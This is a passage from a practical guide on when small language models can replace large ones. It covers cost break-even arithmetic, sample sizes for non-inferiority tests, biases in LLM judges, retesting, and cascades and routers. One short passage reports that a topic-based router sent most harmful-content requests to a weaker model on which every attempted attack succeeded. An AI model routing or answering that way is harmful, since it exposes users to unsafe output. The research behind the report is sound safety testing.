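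The cost is much lower if the model fits on machines that people already have. In a trial, the technology firm Presidio is giving more powerful laptops to about 50 of its heaviest AI users so that they can run smaller models locally (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Presidio has not reported any savings yet.

Even the most compressed version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, so it needs a server with several top-end chips. Amazon has tuned the model for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it is unclear how easy the model will be to run elsewhere. Millward adds that customers who host Ergo themselves are responsible for evaluating it, protecting the data and putting safeguards in place. This work takes staff time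 even in months with few requests.

### Keeping data on site

Running a small model on site can also avoid the cost of preparing data for a commercial model. Suppose a clinic would have to strip names and addresses from each record before sending it to an outside company, which takes a clerk two minutes and costs $1. Adding that saving to the price difference in the summary example raises the break-even loss to ($0.028 + $1) / 0.02, or about $51.

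The small model is now the better choice for the medical note that cost a doctor $10 to correct, provided the doctor notices the mistakes. If doctors miss 5% of bad notes and each missed note does $1,000 of harm, the average loss per bad note is $59.50, and the large model is the better choice again.

Some organisations are not allowed to send their records outside, so they can't use a large commercial model. They should compare the small model's expected cost with the cost of having a person write the note.

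## Testing a small model on one's own material

The break-even formula needs each model's pass rate on the buyer's own requests. Published benchmarks rarely provide this, but a test on a few hundred real requests does. Thirty or forty requests are enough to show that a small model is far worse than the large one, but showing that it is nearly as good usually takes 250 to 700. An LLM judge can do part of the scoring once people have checked its scores on outputs from both models.

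### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to know whether a small model can write the summaries its supervisors use to decide which support calls to open.

1. Decide what makes a digest usable before reading any. Here it might have to name the customer's problem, give anything the agent promised along with the date, and contain nothing that the call contradicts. A digest that falls short on any of these fails. A pass or a fail is more useful than a mark out of five, because the cost formula needs a pass rate.
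2. Draw calls at random from the real log. Then add extra calls that are long, rare (calls in Polish, say) or costly to get wrong, because a random sample will contain too few of them to count.
3. Run both models on the same calls, with the reasoning setting and length limit they would have in daily use. Polish the instructions beforehand on other calls, since instructions tuned on the test calls will do better there than on new ones.
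4. Remove the model names, shuffle the outputs and have one person score both digests of each call, preferably someone who will use them.
5. Work out the size gap for each group of calls as well as for all calls together.

These invented results show why the groups matter.

| Calls | Share of the real log | Calls in the test | Small model | Large model | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 90% | 400 | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
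| Long, in English | 8% | 150 | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| In Polish | 2% | 100 | 60% | 88% | 28 points |

The gap averages 9.5 points over the 650 test calls, which is high because difficult calls make up a much larger share of the test than of the log. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives 3.1 points, the right figure if one model has to handle everything. The group results suggest that it would be better to use the small model only for short English calls. The groups should be chosen before seeing any scores, because splitting the results twenty ways afterwards will probably turn up a gap that is pure chance.

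Before the full test, two people should score the same fifty or so outputs without conferring. If they often disagree, the definition of a usable output needs rewriting. Even professionals can disagree badly. Almaghout and colleagues had two rounds of annotators mark errors in the same translations, and for English into Hindi and Thai the two rounds agreed about as often as they would by chance. An LLM judge agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests one round was faulty.

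### How many requests the test needs

The small model doesn't have to win. It has to be no worse than the large one by more than a set margin, which is the price difference divided by the loss per bad output. For the support-call digests priced earlier, the margin is 5.6 points ($0.028 / $0.50). Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and its size depends on four numbers:

- The margin, for example 3 points.
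- The disagreement rate, which is the share of requests where one model passes and the other fails. Requests that both models pass, or both fail, tell the tester nothing about the gap.
- The one-sided error, usually 5%. This is the chance that a small model whose true gap equals the margin passes the test by luck. It is "one-sided" because only a small model that is worse than the large one is a problem.
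- The power, usually 80%. This is the chance that a small model with no true gap passes.

The number of requests is then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × disagreement rate / margin².

The two constants come from the normal curve, 1.645 for the 5% error and 0.842 for the 80% power. If the models disagree on 10% of requests, a 3-point margin needs 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 690 requests. A 5-point margin needs about 250.

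| Disagreement rate | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 770 | 340 | 120 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 690 | 250 |
| 20% | 3,090 | 1,370 | 490 |

A pilot run on a hundred requests gives a rough estimate of the disagreement rate. The formula assumes a simple random sample, so when a test includes extra difficult cases, it applies to the difficult and ordinary cases separately.

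The comparison uses two counts, the requests that only the large model passed and the requests that only the small model passed. The gap is the first count minus the second, divided by n, the number of requests. Its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is roughly the square root of the two counts' sum, divided by n. The small model passes the test if the upper limit, which is the gap plus 1.645 standard errors, is below the margin. Suppose that in a test of 250 requests, the large model alone passed 14 and the small model alone passed 11. The gap is 1.2 points and the standard error 2.0 points, so the upper limit is 4.5 points, and the small model passes with a 5-point margin but not with a 3-point one.

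Running both models on the same requests saves a lot of work. With separate samples and a true pass rate of 90% for both models, a 3-point margin would take about 1,240 requests per model.

Testers make two common mistakes with small samples. One is to conclude that the models are equal because a test of fifty requests found no significant difference. A test that small would miss most gaps, and Almaghout and colleagues concede that their own significance tests don't establish that judges and people are equivalent. The other is to treat a failed test as proof that the small model is worse. A small model that is actually 1 point behind, well inside the 3-point margin, passes the 690-request test only about half the time.

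The test becomes impractical when errors are expensive. For the medical note that took $10 to correct, the margin is 0.28 points, and showing that a small model is within it would take nearly 80,000 notes. The buyer should then choose the large model without a test of this kind, or find a way to make errors cheaper to correct.

### When the test finds no failures

Some errors are so serious that the buyer cares about their absolute rate, not how the small model compares with a larger one. Suppose a small model summarises 100 hospital letters and never gets a dose wrong. If its true error rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the test can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. In general, no failures in n items still allows a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one letter in a thousand has a wrong dose would take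 about 3,000 letters with no dose errors.

The rule applies to judges too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked for judges that contradicted themselves by preferring summary A to B, B to C and C to A. One judge never did so in 117 sets of three summaries, but according to the paper the true rate could still be near 2.5%.

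### Running each request more than once

A test with one try per request doesn't measure reliability, which can be much lower than the single-try score even for the best models. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, has 136 elementary tasks, each in four closely related versions. Each model tried every version six times. The reliability score is the chance that a model gets 16 tries at a task right, four at each version. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try but averaged 86% on the reliability score.

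Among cheaper models the fall was much steeper.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 83.6% | 41.6% |

The gap between Fable and Haiku grows from 10 points to 32, and the gap between Astra and Luna grows from 22 to 58. On the strict score, both small models would trail by more than nearly any margin a tester might allow.

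These tasks are harder for models than ordinary office work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and more than half of those questions include a picture. On the mathematics and symbol tasks, which are mostly plain text, the gap on the strict score is 13 points between Fable and Haiku but still more than 60 between Astra and Luna.

About half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Most failures also occurred in only one of a task's four versions. A buyer can check for both problems on a small scale by taking fifty requests from the test, rewording each one twice without changing what it asks, and running every version several times. The repeats will show how often the model's answer varies by chance, and the rewordings how often it depends on the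 phrasing. If a model gets a request right on five of six tries, its average score on that request is 83%, but four tries picked at random from the six will all be right only a third of the time (5 of the 15 possible sets of four).

The failures are also worth reading. The smallest models produced 111 of the 132 wrong answers caused by slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result but then gave a different final answer. A program can sometimes catch this error by comparing the two.

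### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Having people mark each output pass or fail is slow, so testers are tempted to use a ready-made automatic score. The oldest ones count overlapping words. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them.

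Like the chrF score for translations, both can rank a wrong output that copies the reference's wording above a right one that doesn't.

*Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*, from January 2026, contains a real case of this kind. The researchers trained several tiny models to describe Python functions and compared them with much larger general ones:

| Model | Parameters | BLEU | ROUGE-L | HumanEval problems solved |
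|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyCodeLM | 150 million | 24.2 | 0.41 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 4.6 | 0.18 | 29.8% |

By both word-overlap scores, ROUGE-L and BLEU, the 150-million-parameter TinyCodeLM describes code far better than a model about 1,500 times its size. The larger model did better when both had to write code, which a program then ran. Writing code is a different task, so this doesn't prove that TinyCodeLM's descriptions are worse, but the overlap scores are very weak evidence that they are better. The tiny models were trained to describe code and probably learned to phrase descriptions the way the references do, while a general model writes in its own style. The two scores also conflict, since CodeT5-small, with 60 million parameters, had the best ROUGE-L of all the models (0.68) and the worst BLEU (3.8).

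This matters for the common advice because the paper counts describing code among the four of six tasks on which small models match large ones. Newer metrics can also mislead, as the automatic ranking at WMT25 did for Egyptian Arabic. Before using any automatic score, a buyer should check that it separates the outputs people passed from the ones they failed.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

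Scoring both models' outputs for 250 calls means reading 500 digests. At a minute each and $30 an hour, that costs about $250. The small model saves 1.8 cents per digest in the earlier example, so it would cover that cost after about 14,000 digests. The cost rises quickly for a 3-point margin or longer documents, which makes an LLM judge attractive. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found set-ups that cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

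A judge can fail good outputs or pass bad ones, and these mistakes distort a comparison in different ways. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 60%, and the true pass rates are 90% for the large model and 80% for the small one. The judge passes 95% of the large model's good outputs and 40% of its bad ones, so the measured pass rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%. The small model's measured pass rate is 84%, so the true gap of 10 points appears as 5.5.

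If people have measured the judge's two rates, a tester can undo this:

true pass rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the small model, this gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 80%, which is correct. The denominator, often called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge on outputs that people have also labelled, and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

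The correction works only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' outputs. The judge may accept a small model's bad outputs more often because they are fluent. If the judge in the example rejects only 40% of them, the small model scores 88%, and the gap between the models appears to be 1.5 points. Correcting that score with the specificity measured on the large model's outputs gives 87%, when the true figure is 80%.

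Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because they were much worse at marking its answers. J, which measures how well a judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.09 and 0.18 for the two judges on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Using one set of human labels to correct both models' scores increased the error, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind.

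The method that did best in Fiedler's tests starts with the pass rate people gave a labelled sample of one model's outputs, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and on the sample. If people pass 84% of the sample, and the judge passes 86% of the sample and 88% of all the outputs, the estimate is a little above 84%. Every model needs its own labelled sample. On the biology questions, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, three times the true gap. On mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, it came within about a point of the true gap. When J is as low as it was for Gemma's biology answers, people should do the scoring.

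The labelled sample needs enough bad outputs to measure the judge's specificity. If a model fails 10% of the time, 100 labelled outputs contain about ten failures, and a judge that catches all ten could still miss a quarter of failures in general. Labelling should continue until the sample includes a few dozen failures from each model.

A simpler question is whether the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this that needs only a modest set of human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to cases where different people labelled different items, by repeatedly swapping one human label for the judge's and checking that agreement within the group doesn't fall by too much. About 100 items were often enough. Passing this test justifies using the judge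 as one more scorer, but it doesn't show that the judge treats both models alike.

### Biases to look for in a judge

A model used as a judge tends to favour its own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same eight rank all the answers. Each judge ranked its own answer higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was almost three places. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, so blinding doesn't remove the bias, and revealing the names reduced it slightly. The study couldn't separate this bias from a preference for other models in the same family, because its family average includes the judge's own answers.

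Many testers use the large model under test as the judge. On this evidence, that would exaggerate the performance gap between the large and small models and make the small one look less suitable than it is. A model from a third developer is a better choice. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing their judges with doctors, so their study doesn't show which judges were most accurate.

Judges also tend to prefer longer outputs. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. When a program held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won only 57%. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher. But if the real use has no length limit, imposing one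 in the test may hide small models' tendency to leave more out of summaries.

In some set-ups, the order in which a judge sees two summaries affects its verdict. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and made the judge pick a winner. Depending on the judge and the layout, 24% to 53% of verdicts flipped with the order, and judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. Soumik found almost no order effect in five judges. One likely reason is that those judges could call a tie, whereas Zarei and colleagues forced a choice between summaries of nearly equal quality. When Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them compare the summaries criterion by criterion, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. Their study measured only the judges' consistency, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts were correct.

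Formatting had the strongest effect in Soumik's tests. Given the same content with and without headings and bullet points, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time on the same 30 pairs. Stripping the formatting from both models' outputs before judging removes the problem. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, and tone is much harder to strip out than formatting.

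In Soumik's best set-up, the judge scored several criteria and reasoned step by step. It ran twice with the order swapped, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. The mid-priced Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's verdicts 71% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, which cost about 15 times as much per comparison, matched them 69.5% of the time. So a smaller model can judge as well as a larger one, at least between these two models, but 71% agreement is too low to rely on for any single output.

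LLM judges can consistently miss a particular kind of fault, such as translation into the wrong variety of Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues found this fault in about 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations they studied, and the LLM judges consistently gave those translations high scores despite instructions to give them zero. A person therefore needs to read some outputs from every group in the test, including groups where the judge finds no problems.

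### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular version of each model, at particular settings, on a particular mix of requests. Any of these can change without the buyer doing anything. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash while the *Humanity's First Exam* team was building its questions. By the time the team ran its evaluation, Google had retired that model and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the team finished collecting questions in July 2026, and the paper appeared in November.

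A model's settings can affect its results as much as its version does. Increasing the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to its maximum raised its score for answering correctly on all 16 tries from 35% to 68%. A company that lowers the effort setting to save money should test the model again at that setting, as it would a different model.

The test is worth repeating when the provider announces a new version or retires an old one, when someone changes the instructions or the reasoning setting, and when the requests themselves change, for instance after the company starts selling in Poland. The first two kinds of change take little work to check, because the test set already exists and a judge that people have validated can compare new outputs with old ones. People need to validate the judge again if the new model writes in a different style. Part of the test set should be hidden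 from whoever writes the instructions, so that they can't tailor the instructions to it. *Humanity's First Exam* keeps about 80% of its questions private for a similar reason.

If a small model fails the test today, a newer one may pass within a year or so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated from data up to August 2025 that the best models able to run on one top-end consumer graphics card match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. The estimate includes models of up to about 33 billion parameters, so the lag for models under 15 billion is probably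 longer still.

According to a newer Epoch AI estimate, which covers open-weight models of any size, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in Epoch's overall capability index is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the leading open-weight models are far too large for a single graphics card, so the estimate is useful to a company that can run its own servers or rent them, but is of little use for judging small models.

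For a buyer, the useful comparison is between a small model's pass rate and the rate that was good enough when the test began. Suppose 90% of the large model's digests pass today, 78% of the small model's do, and 88% would be enough. In a year, the newest large model may reach 97% and a new small model 90%. The company can then switch to the small model, unless the large model's extra 7 points are worth more than the difference in price.

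## Using small and large models together

A company that has tested both models can send most requests to the small one and keep the large one for the rest. Two simple methods have the best evidence. One is a fixed table that assigns a model to each type of request. The other runs the small model first and calls the large one only when the small model's answer fails a reliable test. Software that picks a model for each request often does no better than the table.

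### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement, based on the support-call test, is to use the small model for short English calls, which are 90% of the total, and the large model for everything else. At that test's pass rates, 94.5% of all digests would be usable, compared with 95.4% if the large model wrote them all. At the earlier prices of $0.002 and $0.03 per digest, the average cost falls from 3 cents to half a cent. The company saves $2.80 for each usable digest it gives up, while a bad digest costs a supervisor only about 50 cents.

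| Arrangement | What picks the model | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model per task type | A written rule | Types that a program can tell apart, and a test of both models on each |
| Router | Software that reads each request before any model answers | Something in the request that predicts how much the large model would add |
| Cascade | A check on the small model's answer | A cheap check that catches most bad answers, and time for a second attempt |
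| Splitting one job | A plan that gives each step to a model | Steps with clear boundaries, and a way to notice a bad one |

A cascade uses the small model's answer as well as the request to decide whether to call the large model, whereas a router has only the request. However, a cascade has to run the small model every time. In their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note that working systems often combine these methods.

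### What a cascade costs

In the coding tasks from the break-even example, the small model costs $0.05 and passes 65%, and the large one costs $0.50 and passes 85%. We assume that tests catch every failure.

1. The small model attempts every task, for $0.05 each.
2. The tests accept 65% of the results.
3. The large model attempts the other 35%, which adds 0.35 × $0.50, or $0.175 per task on average.

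The total is $0.225 per task, 55% less than the large model alone.

A cascade's gain over the large model alone is limited to the tasks that the small model solves and the large one misses. For example, if the small model solves 65% of tasks and the large model solves 85%, including everything the small one does, then the large model solves 20 of the 35 tasks in every hundred that the small model fails, or 57% of them, and the total stays at 85%. Applying the large model's overall 85% pass rate to those 35 tasks would give a total of about 95%, which is too high because the tasks the small model fails are harder than average.

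With a perfect check, the cascade is cheaper than the large model whenever

small model's pass rate > small model's price / large model's price.

The threshold here is 10%, so even a poor small model is worth trying first if the tests are reliable and nobody is waiting.

Everything depends on the check, as the same two models show with worse ones:

| Check on the small model's result | Tasks passed on | Cost per task | Right results |
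|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | 35% | $0.225 | 85% |
| Catches 60% of failures | 21% | $0.155 | 77% |
| Catches 60% of failures and rejects 20% of good results | 34% | $0.220 | 77% |
| Rejects 35% of results at random | 35% | $0.225 | 72% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | $0.050 | 65% |
| (Large model alone) | 100% | $0.500 | 85% |

The second check lowers the bill because it accepts faulty results on 14 of every 100 tasks. The large model would have gotten 8 of those right. The cascade is no longer worth using instead of the large model alone once a faulty result does more than about $4.30 of damage. False alarms only add to the bill, since the large model redoes work that was already good.

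The share of tasks passed on to the large model is the easiest figure to monitor, but it is almost no help in judging how well the check works. It is 34% or 35% whether the check is perfect, mediocre or random. Telling these apart requires someone to read a sample of the results the check accepted.

As the terminal tasks showed, a small model is poor at judging its own work, so a cascade that relied on it to check its own answers would get results close to those in the "accepts everything" row. Tests are a much better check on code, although METR found that maintainers would reject many changes that pass.

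### A cascade on real bugs

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, ran 36 open-weight models on the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They set the cutoff for a small model at 40 billion parameters. The two models they chose for the cascade come from the same family, and the gap between them is wider on bugs that would take a skilled engineer longer to fix.

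| Engineer's time | Share of tasks | GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion) | GLM-4.7 (355 billion) | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 52% | 36% | 68% | 32 points |
| Over an hour | 9% | 2% | 36% | 34 points |

In one bug-fixing cascade, the small model tries each task first, under a time limit. If it runs out of time or its code fails the tests, the large model starts from scratch. With a two-hour limit, the cascade used 16.4% less GPU time than the large model alone, and 33.5% less on the easiest tasks. The share of bugs fixed rose from 71.2% to 73.4%, but each model ran only once per task, so the rise may be due to chance.

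The saving is far below the 55% of the worked example because the small model fixed only about 43% of the bugs and, judging by the totals, each of its attempts used perhaps a quarter as much computing as the large model's, rather than a tenth. The saving is also a best case in one respect, because the researchers calculated it from recorded runs using the benchmark's own tests as the check. Those tests come from the real fix, so a team facing a new bug wouldn't have them.

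The cascade averaged 85 minutes per task, compared with 42 for the large model alone. Cutting the time limit to half an hour reduced the cascade's average to 66 minutes. These times are fine for work that runs overnight but irritating for a programmer who is waiting.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated a router that knew the benchmark's difficulty labels, which real routers don't have. It saved 17.9%, only slightly more than the cascade. The labels don't help much here because the small model still fails most of the middle group.

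Two variants deal with the wasted attempts. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes a cascade for code on a local machine that can work with a single model. The model makes four attempts and, only if those fail the tests, up to four more with reasoning mode on. The other variant stops a hopeless attempt early. If a report says that invoices in Lisbon carry the wrong date, the fix could be one line or a redesign of how the program stores dates, and a few minutes of searching the code may show which is needed. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) let the cheap model take three steps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on past attempts then reads the record and estimates how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If the estimate is low, the expensive model starts afresh, since showing it the cheap model's reasoning can lead it into the same mistakes.

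One study scored routers on a scale where 0 is no better than mixing the two models at random and 1 means the expensive model's results at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek V3.2 backed by Gemini 3 Pro, its router scored 0.78, about 0.15 more than the same router reading only the bug report. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) similarly concludes that missing information holds coding routers back more than weak reasoning does.

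### How routers compare with simpler choices

Li, Zhang and colleagues published the fullest comparison of routers, *LLMRouterBench*, in January 2026. They collected about 400,000 answers by 33 models to questions from 21 datasets and ran ten routing methods on them. In one half of the benchmark, which used ten datasets, routers chose among 13 full-size models with very different prices.

| Choice of model | Average accuracy | Cost |
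|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for everything | 66.0% | $126 |
| Avengers-Pro, the best router | 68.6% | $124 |
| FrugalGPT, a cascade | 59.7% | $59 |
| OpenRouter, a commercial router | 49.7% | $82 |
| The best model for each dataset | 69.2% | $126 |
| The cheapest right model for each question | 85.7% | $23 |

Several routers did worse than using GPT-5 alone. OpenRouter chose from its own list of models, which included GPT-5, and its score covers only nine datasets because it couldn't run the one that needs tools. FrugalGPT is a cascade that used a trained scorer, rather than tests, to decide whether to accept the cheaper model's answer. It scored 6 points lower than GPT-5 alone.

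Avengers-Pro did best, and could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. It sorts past questions into 64 groups of similar ones, then answers each new question with whichever model has the best record on that question's group, weighted by cost. This is close to a 64-row table of task types. A plain table with one row per dataset scored slightly higher.

The published figures allow a cruder test, in which a fixed table assigns each type of task to one of two models. GPT-5 handles mathematics, contest programming, expert-level questions and tool use. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model with a seventeenth of GPT-5's output price, handles factual questions, broad knowledge, general instructions and bug fixing. This table scores 66.5% for $83, which is slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone and 34% cheaper, matching the best router. It has the benefit of hindsight because the same scores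 were used to build and test it, but it involves very few choices, and a company could make them from its own test.

The perfect router in the last row scores 17 points higher than everything else. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to questions that only one or a few models get right. In the other half of their benchmark, where routers chose among 20 small models, there were 410 questions that at most three models answered correctly. Two of the best routers got about 24% of these right, while choosing a model at random would get at most 15%.

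A real router cannot close the whole gap to the perfect router, which is built from results known in advance and so benefits from every lucky guess. If 13 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 98% of the time. On GPQA, where every question has four options, the perfect router scores 97% and GPT-5 scores 84%, and some of that difference must come from lucky guesses that no router could predict.

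*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 12 routers and about 8,400 questions. Commercial products had no general advantage. GPT-5, which has a built-in router, came seventh overall, and the commercial router Not Diamond came last because it often chose expensive models. Not Diamond answered correctly with the cheapest suitable model on only 1.6% of questions. Most routers relied too heavily on their strongest model and missed cases where a small one would do.

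Two routers cut costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% of accuracy. One of them, vLLM Semantic Router, sorts requests into fixed categories and sends each one to the model that scores best in its category. When researchers reworded requests or added typing errors, the sorter kept its original choice only 35% of the time. It is safer to sort by something more stable than wording, such as the form or program a request came from.

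### Routers that go by topic

A router can learn to treat code as hard without learning to tell hard coding requests from easy ones. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, built the DSC benchmark to test for this. It includes simple requests that a weak model should answer as well as a strong one, such as writing code to add up a list or solving a one-step arithmetic problem. They gave these requests to three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and a small model, and to two commercial routers from Amazon that each chose within one family of models. The table shows the share of requests that went to the stronger model.

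| Simple requests | Three open-source routers | Amazon, Meta models | Amazon, Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 92–100% | 32% | 30% |
| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8–100% | 24% | 7% |
| One-step arithmetic | 98–100% | 70% | 64% |
| Plain translations | 94–100% | 65% | 80% |

The open-source routers sent GPT-4o almost everything that looked like code, mathematics or translation, but in another test they sent it only 20% to 55% of the writing tasks. The Amazon routers did better on code but still sent most one-step sums to the larger model. These routers and models date from 2024, and newer routers may be better. The benchmark shows that a saving on a mixed set of questions can mislead, because a router can achieve it by sending every essay to the small model and every sum to the large one.

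Routing requests by topic also creates a safety risk. One open-source router sent only 4% of requests for harmful content to GPT-4o and the rest to the weaker model, Mistral-7B. All of the attacks the researchers tried on Mistral-7B succeeded.

More recently, LiteLLM, a company that makes routing software, ran its *Auto Routing Benchmark* on 300 prompts and three Gemini 3 models at different prices. One of its own routers scores a prompt's complexity from features such as code and words that signal reasoning. The score was little better than chance at predicting whether the cheap model's answer would be good enough (0.524, where 0.5 is chance). A second router, which compares a prompt with labelled examples, did clearly better than random assignment at the same cost.

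The cheap model alone was hard to beat. On 90 reasoning questions with checkable answers, it got 81 right and the flagship got 82, and it cost 38 times less across the whole test. The better router also got 82 right, but cost 16 to 20 times as much as the cheap model. The cheap model was good enough for 90% of the reasoning questions but only 50% of the ordinary chat, the reverse of the common advice. This is partly because an LLM judge compared the chat answers with the flagship's, which is a stricter test than checking whether the final number is right.

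### Routing by expected gain

A router with a limited budget should use the large model for the requests where it would improve most on the small model's output, so it needs to predict that improvement for each request. Suppose a company can afford the large model for only one of two sentences it wants translated. On the first, the small model's translation would score 40 and the large model's 45. On the second, they would score 80 and 95. A router that selects the harder sentence, or the one the small model translates worse, would send the first to the large model and gain 5 points, while selecting the sentence with the larger improvement would gain 15.

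*RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested routing in translation between English and Chinese and between English and Russian. It used models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, both below the 15-billion threshold for small models, and sent 30% of the sentences to the larger one. The router is part of the small model. Before any translation begins, it uses that model's internal representation of the request to predict how much better the larger model's translation would be. An automatic metric scored the translations out of 100.

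| How the router picks the 30% | Average gain per sentence sent to the larger model |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.8 |
| Longest sentences | 9.4 |
| Predicted difficulty (best outside predictor) | 11.3 |
| Predicted quality of the small model's translation | 11.8 |
| Predicted gain | 12.1 |
| Actual quality of the small model's translation | 16.7 |
| Actual gain | 19.5 |

The principle is clearest in the last two rows, where routing with perfect knowledge of which translations are poor does worse than routing with perfect knowledge of the gain. In practice, predicting gain beat predicting quality by only 0.3 or 0.4 points. Every trained predictor did much better than chance, and even sentence length, which is trivial to measure, achieved about half of the best router's improvement over random choice.

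Sending a sentence to the larger model sometimes makes the translation worse. The score fell by 5 points or more for about 8% of the sentences that the gain router sent on. In one headline about "WA's jails", the small model kept the abbreviation, but the larger one expanded it to Western Australia, the wrong place. When the researchers had the small model translate first and used a quality score on its draft as a second filter, the share of these losses fell to 5.7% and the average gain rose to 16.7. That equals the gain from knowing the draft's actual quality, so the filter probably used the human reference translation, and a company without one should expect a smaller gain.

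### Splitting one job

The 80-page case file from earlier is a good task to split between a small and a large model. The small model reads one page at a time and lists every dated statement, and the large model reads only the lists and looks for conflicts. Small models leave out little when the text is as short as a page. If the file has 50,000 tokens and the lists come to 8,000, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 together costs about 11 cents, compared with 44 cents for Fable alone. If the small model leaves a statement off its list, the large model never receives it, so someone should compare the lists with a few pages of the file.

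*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper, argues that most of the calls an agent makes are fairly simple, yet developers usually send them all to one large general model.

Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* describes a router built for LiteLLM that divides the work of bug-fixing agents among three models. The router uses the agent's recent commands to tell whether it is reading files, editing them or running tests, and switches category only after two consecutive commands of a new kind. DeepSeek V4 Flash does the reading, Claude Haiku 4.5 the testing and Claude Opus 5 the editing. On nine bugs, the mixture cost $1.51, 46% less than the $2.82 for Opus alone, but took 205 steps instead of 112. Reading made up 73% of all the steps and cost 14 cents.

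The comparison covers only the nine bugs that both set-ups fixed, out of twelve that the router tried. The other three accounted for more than half of the full run's $3.12 cost. Twelve bugs are also too few to show that quality held up. Routing is still sound for this kind of work, because a wrong turn while reading files usually adds a few inexpensive steps, whereas a wrong edit goes into the product.

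Another way to divide a job is to give a small model tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, for the parts it does badly. In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026, ACL industry track) tested 27 models of roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer on 20 sets of financial tasks. Each model worked alone, then as an agent with a calculator, Wikipedia and web search, then as a team in which a supervisor handed tasks to three specialists.

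| | Alone | With tools | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality relative to the model alone | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
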